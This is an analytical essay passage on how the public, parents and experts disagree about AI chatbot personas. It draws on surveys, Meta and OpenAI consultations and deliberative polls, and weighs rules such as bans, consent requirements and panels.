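Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies from a model without safety filters to prompts about gender. Each person scored five replies on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. When several people rated the same reply, their scores differed in 85.3 per cent of cases.

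That figure makes the disagreement look worse than it was, because it counts a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement. If three people each tossed a coin to choose between the same two scores, they would disagree 75 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is a better measure. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. For toxicity, it was 0.38 among women and the same among men.

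Men also rated the replies as less toxic than women did, after allowing for age, politics, ethnicity and country. The reported difference is 18 per cent, which the statistical method suggests is a difference in the odds of giving a higher rating, not in the scores themselves. Dividing people into groups doesn't produce a consensus, though, because women disagreed with one another about as much as men did.

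Groups of raters also differ in how they judge pictures. In simulations reported in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), small panels of women flagged 9 to 14 more pictures as harmful than panels of men did for each type of violation. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged as biased 24 to 28 pictures that other groups had marked safe. Age made little difference to judgements of explicit or violent pictures. If panels judged personas the same way, it would be especially hard to agree on which ethnic stereotypes belong on a shared list.

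People agree more about which uses of AI are acceptable. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate how acceptable they found uses drawn from a list of 100. Differences between the uses explained 36.7 per cent of the variation in the ratings, which they take as a sign of widely shared judgement. The rest came from differences between people and from chance.

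About 70 people in the study rated each use, so a second group of the same size would probably rank the uses in nearly the same order. A government could then say with some confidence what the public finds unacceptable on average, even if many individuals disagreed with that average. The study also found that perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability predicted the average ratings very accurately, but none of these qualities can be determined from a persona's name alone.

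People can also dislike something without wanting to ban it. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 American adults and found that they supported such agents existing for other people far more than they wanted them for themselves. Someone who would never talk to a romantic chatbot may still think a neighbour should be free to.

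### What companies learned by asking the public

In October 2023, Meta consulted the public about romantic chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend of online discussion with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read arguments on both sides, met in small groups, questioned experts and gave their opinions before and after the weekend.

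Participants agreed fairly well on honesty in courtship. After the discussions, between 63 and 71 per cent in each country thought people should use a chatbot to help them form a relationship only if the other person knew. Between 11 and 20 per cent would have allowed it even if the other person did not know. The question covers a shy man who wants help with his messages as well as a scammer, so presumably a much larger majority would require disclosure in cases of fraud.

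Opinions differed more on whether informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Support was about 20 percentage points higher among American men than women, both before and after the discussions. Before the discussions, support for romantic and other unrestricted uses was 20 to 40 points higher among Americans aged 44 and under than among older Americans.

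Discussion reduced disagreement in some places but not in others. In Spain, the gap between men and women on romantic use fell from about 19 points to 12, but a new gap opened between age groups as participants aged 18 to 24 became less supportive and older participants became more supportive.

OpenAI reported more agreement when it consulted the public about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to a series of prompts. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were often about politics, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience. Most of the problems caused by personas of real people also involve politics or sex.

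The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced that model. Participants also judged each reply in isolation, so they could approve of erotic writing, for example, without having to consider children's safety or whether users might become emotionally dependent.

Asking the public for rules doesn't necessarily produce a list of prohibitions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model trained on principles drawn from public input. On contentious topics, the model tended to present the matter positively instead of refusing to discuss it.

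### Where parents and experts drew the line

People are most likely to agree about children. Yu and colleagues interviewed eight parents and 13 experts in their main study and found a strong consensus that sexually explicit conversation is inappropriate for anyone under 18.

Participants disagreed about milder romantic role-play. Twelve, described as seven experts and five parents, thought it could be acceptable depending on the child's maturity, the character's age and how the conversation developed. Some compared it to teenage romance novels, or thought it might help a young person practise setting boundaries. Six others, described as four parents and two experts, considered it unacceptable for all minors. They feared it would teach unrealistic expectations or make children less wary of predators. At least one of these counts must be wrong, because they add up to nine parents and only eight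 took part.

Parents also tended to treat a conversation as high-risk as soon as one worrying subject came up, whereas experts looked for patterns over time. A parent and a psychologist could therefore agree that emotional dependence is harmful and still disagree about whether a particular chat shows it.

The split shows that agreement can be strong on a narrow question, such as explicit content for minors, and disappear when the question becomes slightly broader, though there were too few participants to show what parents in general think. The pattern seems similar for adults. In surveys, large majorities of Americans condemned making sexual deepfakes without consent, but Americans in Meta's forum were divided over romantic chatbots that depict nobody in particular.

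### Who is missing from the panels

Yu and colleagues used conversations donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21 but, as they acknowledge, did not ask any young people for their own assessment. Meta's forum was open only to adults. Teenagers may judge some of these characters less harshly than their parents do, but they may also notice dangers that adults miss, and in Spain the youngest adults were the ones who became more cautious.

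Language and country exclude many more people. OpenAI's participants had to read English. *SimBench* (2025) describes DICES, a widely varied set of safety judgements on 990 chatbot conversations, but all 173 raters were in the United States or India. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes another Meta forum, held in October 2024 with nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. This broadened the range of countries, but the subject had changed to AI agents, so the second forum did not simply add participants to the earlier discussion.

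A representative panel can give very little say to the people a rule would affect most. About eight of the 393 Americans in Meta's 2023 forum (2 per cent) were nonbinary, and the report lists no nonbinary participants in the other three countries. If such a panel voted on whether models may speak as a nonbinary person, almost all the voters would be deciding for a group they don't belong to.

People whom chatbots have imitated are even harder to find. None of these consultations recruited participants because they had been targets, so a panel would include someone in Vanniall's or Drew Crecente's position only by chance. Targets could explain harms that other participants might never think of, but they shouldn't have the only say, because some, such as a senator who resents a satirical chatbot, may want to forbid satire.

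### What a ban on scammers would lose

A simulated scammer can teach people to recognise scams, even though it seems an obvious persona to forbid. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, still in development, in which two models talk to each other. One plays a scammer who creates a sense of urgency and keeps asking for private information, and the other plays a kind, trusting target. The learner advises the target and tries to stop the scam.

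This lets people make mistakes without losing money, and it casts them as a worried friend, which may be easier to learn from than being fooled. Cartoon icons and bright colours show that the conversation is a game. Hoffman and colleagues also ask participants whether they have been scammed before, because the exercise could upset someone who has.

They judged the simulated conversations realistic but had not yet tested whether the game helps people spot real scams. A related system, Rehearsal, gives some reason for optimism. It simulates arguments so that people can practise resolving them, and Hoffman and colleagues report that it improved on an ordinary teaching method by an average of 67 per cent. However, resolving an argument is a different skill from recognising a fraud, especially a romance scam that takes weeks to develop.

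Whether a ban is worthwhile also depends on how many criminals it would stop. Suppose scammers using one company's models steal $100 million a year, and those responsible for 90 per cent of the losses would switch to another model if the company banned scammer personas. The ban would then save victims $10 million a year. If training with simulated scammers would have prevented larger losses, the ban would do more harm than good.

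These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But scammers can switch to a downloadable model that no company controls, while schools and banks are more likely to obey the ban. The ban would also have prevented Gressel and colleagues' experiment, which needed a model to play a false friend in order to find out how dangerous one could be.

An exception for training and research would resolve much of this disagreement, but the persona would no longer be completely forbidden. Somebody would also have to decide who qualifies, since a scammer can claim to be a trainer.

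The balance is different for sexual content about a minor, or a sexual scene between the user and a named adult who hasn't agreed to it. Banning these would prevent very little that anyone has good reason to want. Most people's reluctance to ban a persona comes from its other uses, which suggests banning these uses rather than the persona itself.

### Forbidding combinations

Cheng and colleagues' dimensions are well suited to writing rules that forbid certain combinations of features instead of whole personas. Such a rule could allow a senator as a persona but forbid placing a named real person in a sexual scene with the user, or having a psychiatrist persona tell someone seeking treatment that it is licensed. Laws and company rules already agree on forbidding combinations of this kind in fraud and in sexual content involving minors.

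Whether a conversation is harmful may depend on context outside it. A message in which a senator asks for an urgent donation could belong in a training exercise, a novel or a real fraud, and the words might be identical. The model relies on the user's description of the context, and a criminal has every reason to describe a harmless one. Forbidding all such messages would block the legitimate uses too, while allowing them would also allow the fraud.

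This objection matters much less when people object to the conversation itself. A company can stop Muse from playing Vanniall in a sexual scene without knowing what a fan will do with the scene. Combinations are therefore a good basis for a rule about sexual role-play and a weaker one for a rule about fraud.

### Asking the target

Another proposal is to let the person being imitated decide. This would protect Vanniall and Swift, and it explains why a singer may license a chatbot of herself that nobody else may make without her permission. It also removes the need for everyone to agree on which portrayals are degrading, since people feel differently about how others portray them.

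A general consent rule would let powerful people forbid satire, as Meta's 2024 permission rule did. Its defenders could limit it to sexual scenes and close copies of private people, where there is less public interest in overriding a refusal. That limit is sensible, but setting it requires deciding which uses of a persona matter enough to need permission, and people disagree about that too.

Requiring consent also doesn't help with the invented suitor, Emilie or Big sis Billie, because none of them is a real person who could refuse. One nonbinary person also can't consent for all the others. These cases need separate rules about deceiving the person talking to the persona or misrepresenting a group.

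### Agreeing on who decides

People who can't agree on a rule might still agree on a fair way to settle disputes. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) make this argument about a different problem, how to tell when a chatbot's influence on political opinions is legitimate. Their standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens studies balanced material and discusses it before answering. People need only accept this process, without agreeing on the conclusion in advance.

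Hewitt and colleagues found that four earlier American polls, in which people discussed proposals with each other, had reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points on a 0 to 10 scale (p = 0.02). One of the four was the American part of Meta's 2023 forum. When 4,088 people discussed the same proposals with chatbots instead, the gap did not shrink (+0.03, p = 0.71), so talking to a model evidently did not have the same effect as talking to people who disagree.

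A reduction of 0.31 points is real but small. Hewitt and colleagues also note that deliberation reduces polarisation more on complicated policy questions than on symbolic ones closely tied to identity. How votes should be counted is a policy question of this kind, but whether a model may joke in the voice of a religious leader, or play a member of a minority, seems closer to a symbolic one.

Companies have begun to consult the public together. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a November 2025 event with 503 people in India and the United States. Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash also took part. A similar forum could consider personas, and a shared rule would make it harder for users to get from one company what another refuses. Companies wouldn't have to settle every case at once. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's process for revising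 individual rules as it learns from use and feedback.

The weakness of this approach is that people may instead disagree about who has the final say. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which of the public's preferences to adopt, and Meta can reject rule changes its Oversight Board recommends. A panel that only advises may have little effect, while one with the power to decide would need to justify its decisions to the people it outvotes.

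Even the method of counting opinions can change the result. When Ali and colleagues trained models on people's ratings, keeping all the conflicting ratings reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than replacing them with the majority rating. The experiment shows that majority rule can discard useful information about what some people find offensive, but it concerned training data and doesn't show how a panel should vote.

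Even a panel with a good method and real authority could rule only on disputes that reach it. The makers of a satirical chatbot would appeal if a company removed it, but private role-play would seldom reach the panel, because the person being imitated rarely learns of it.
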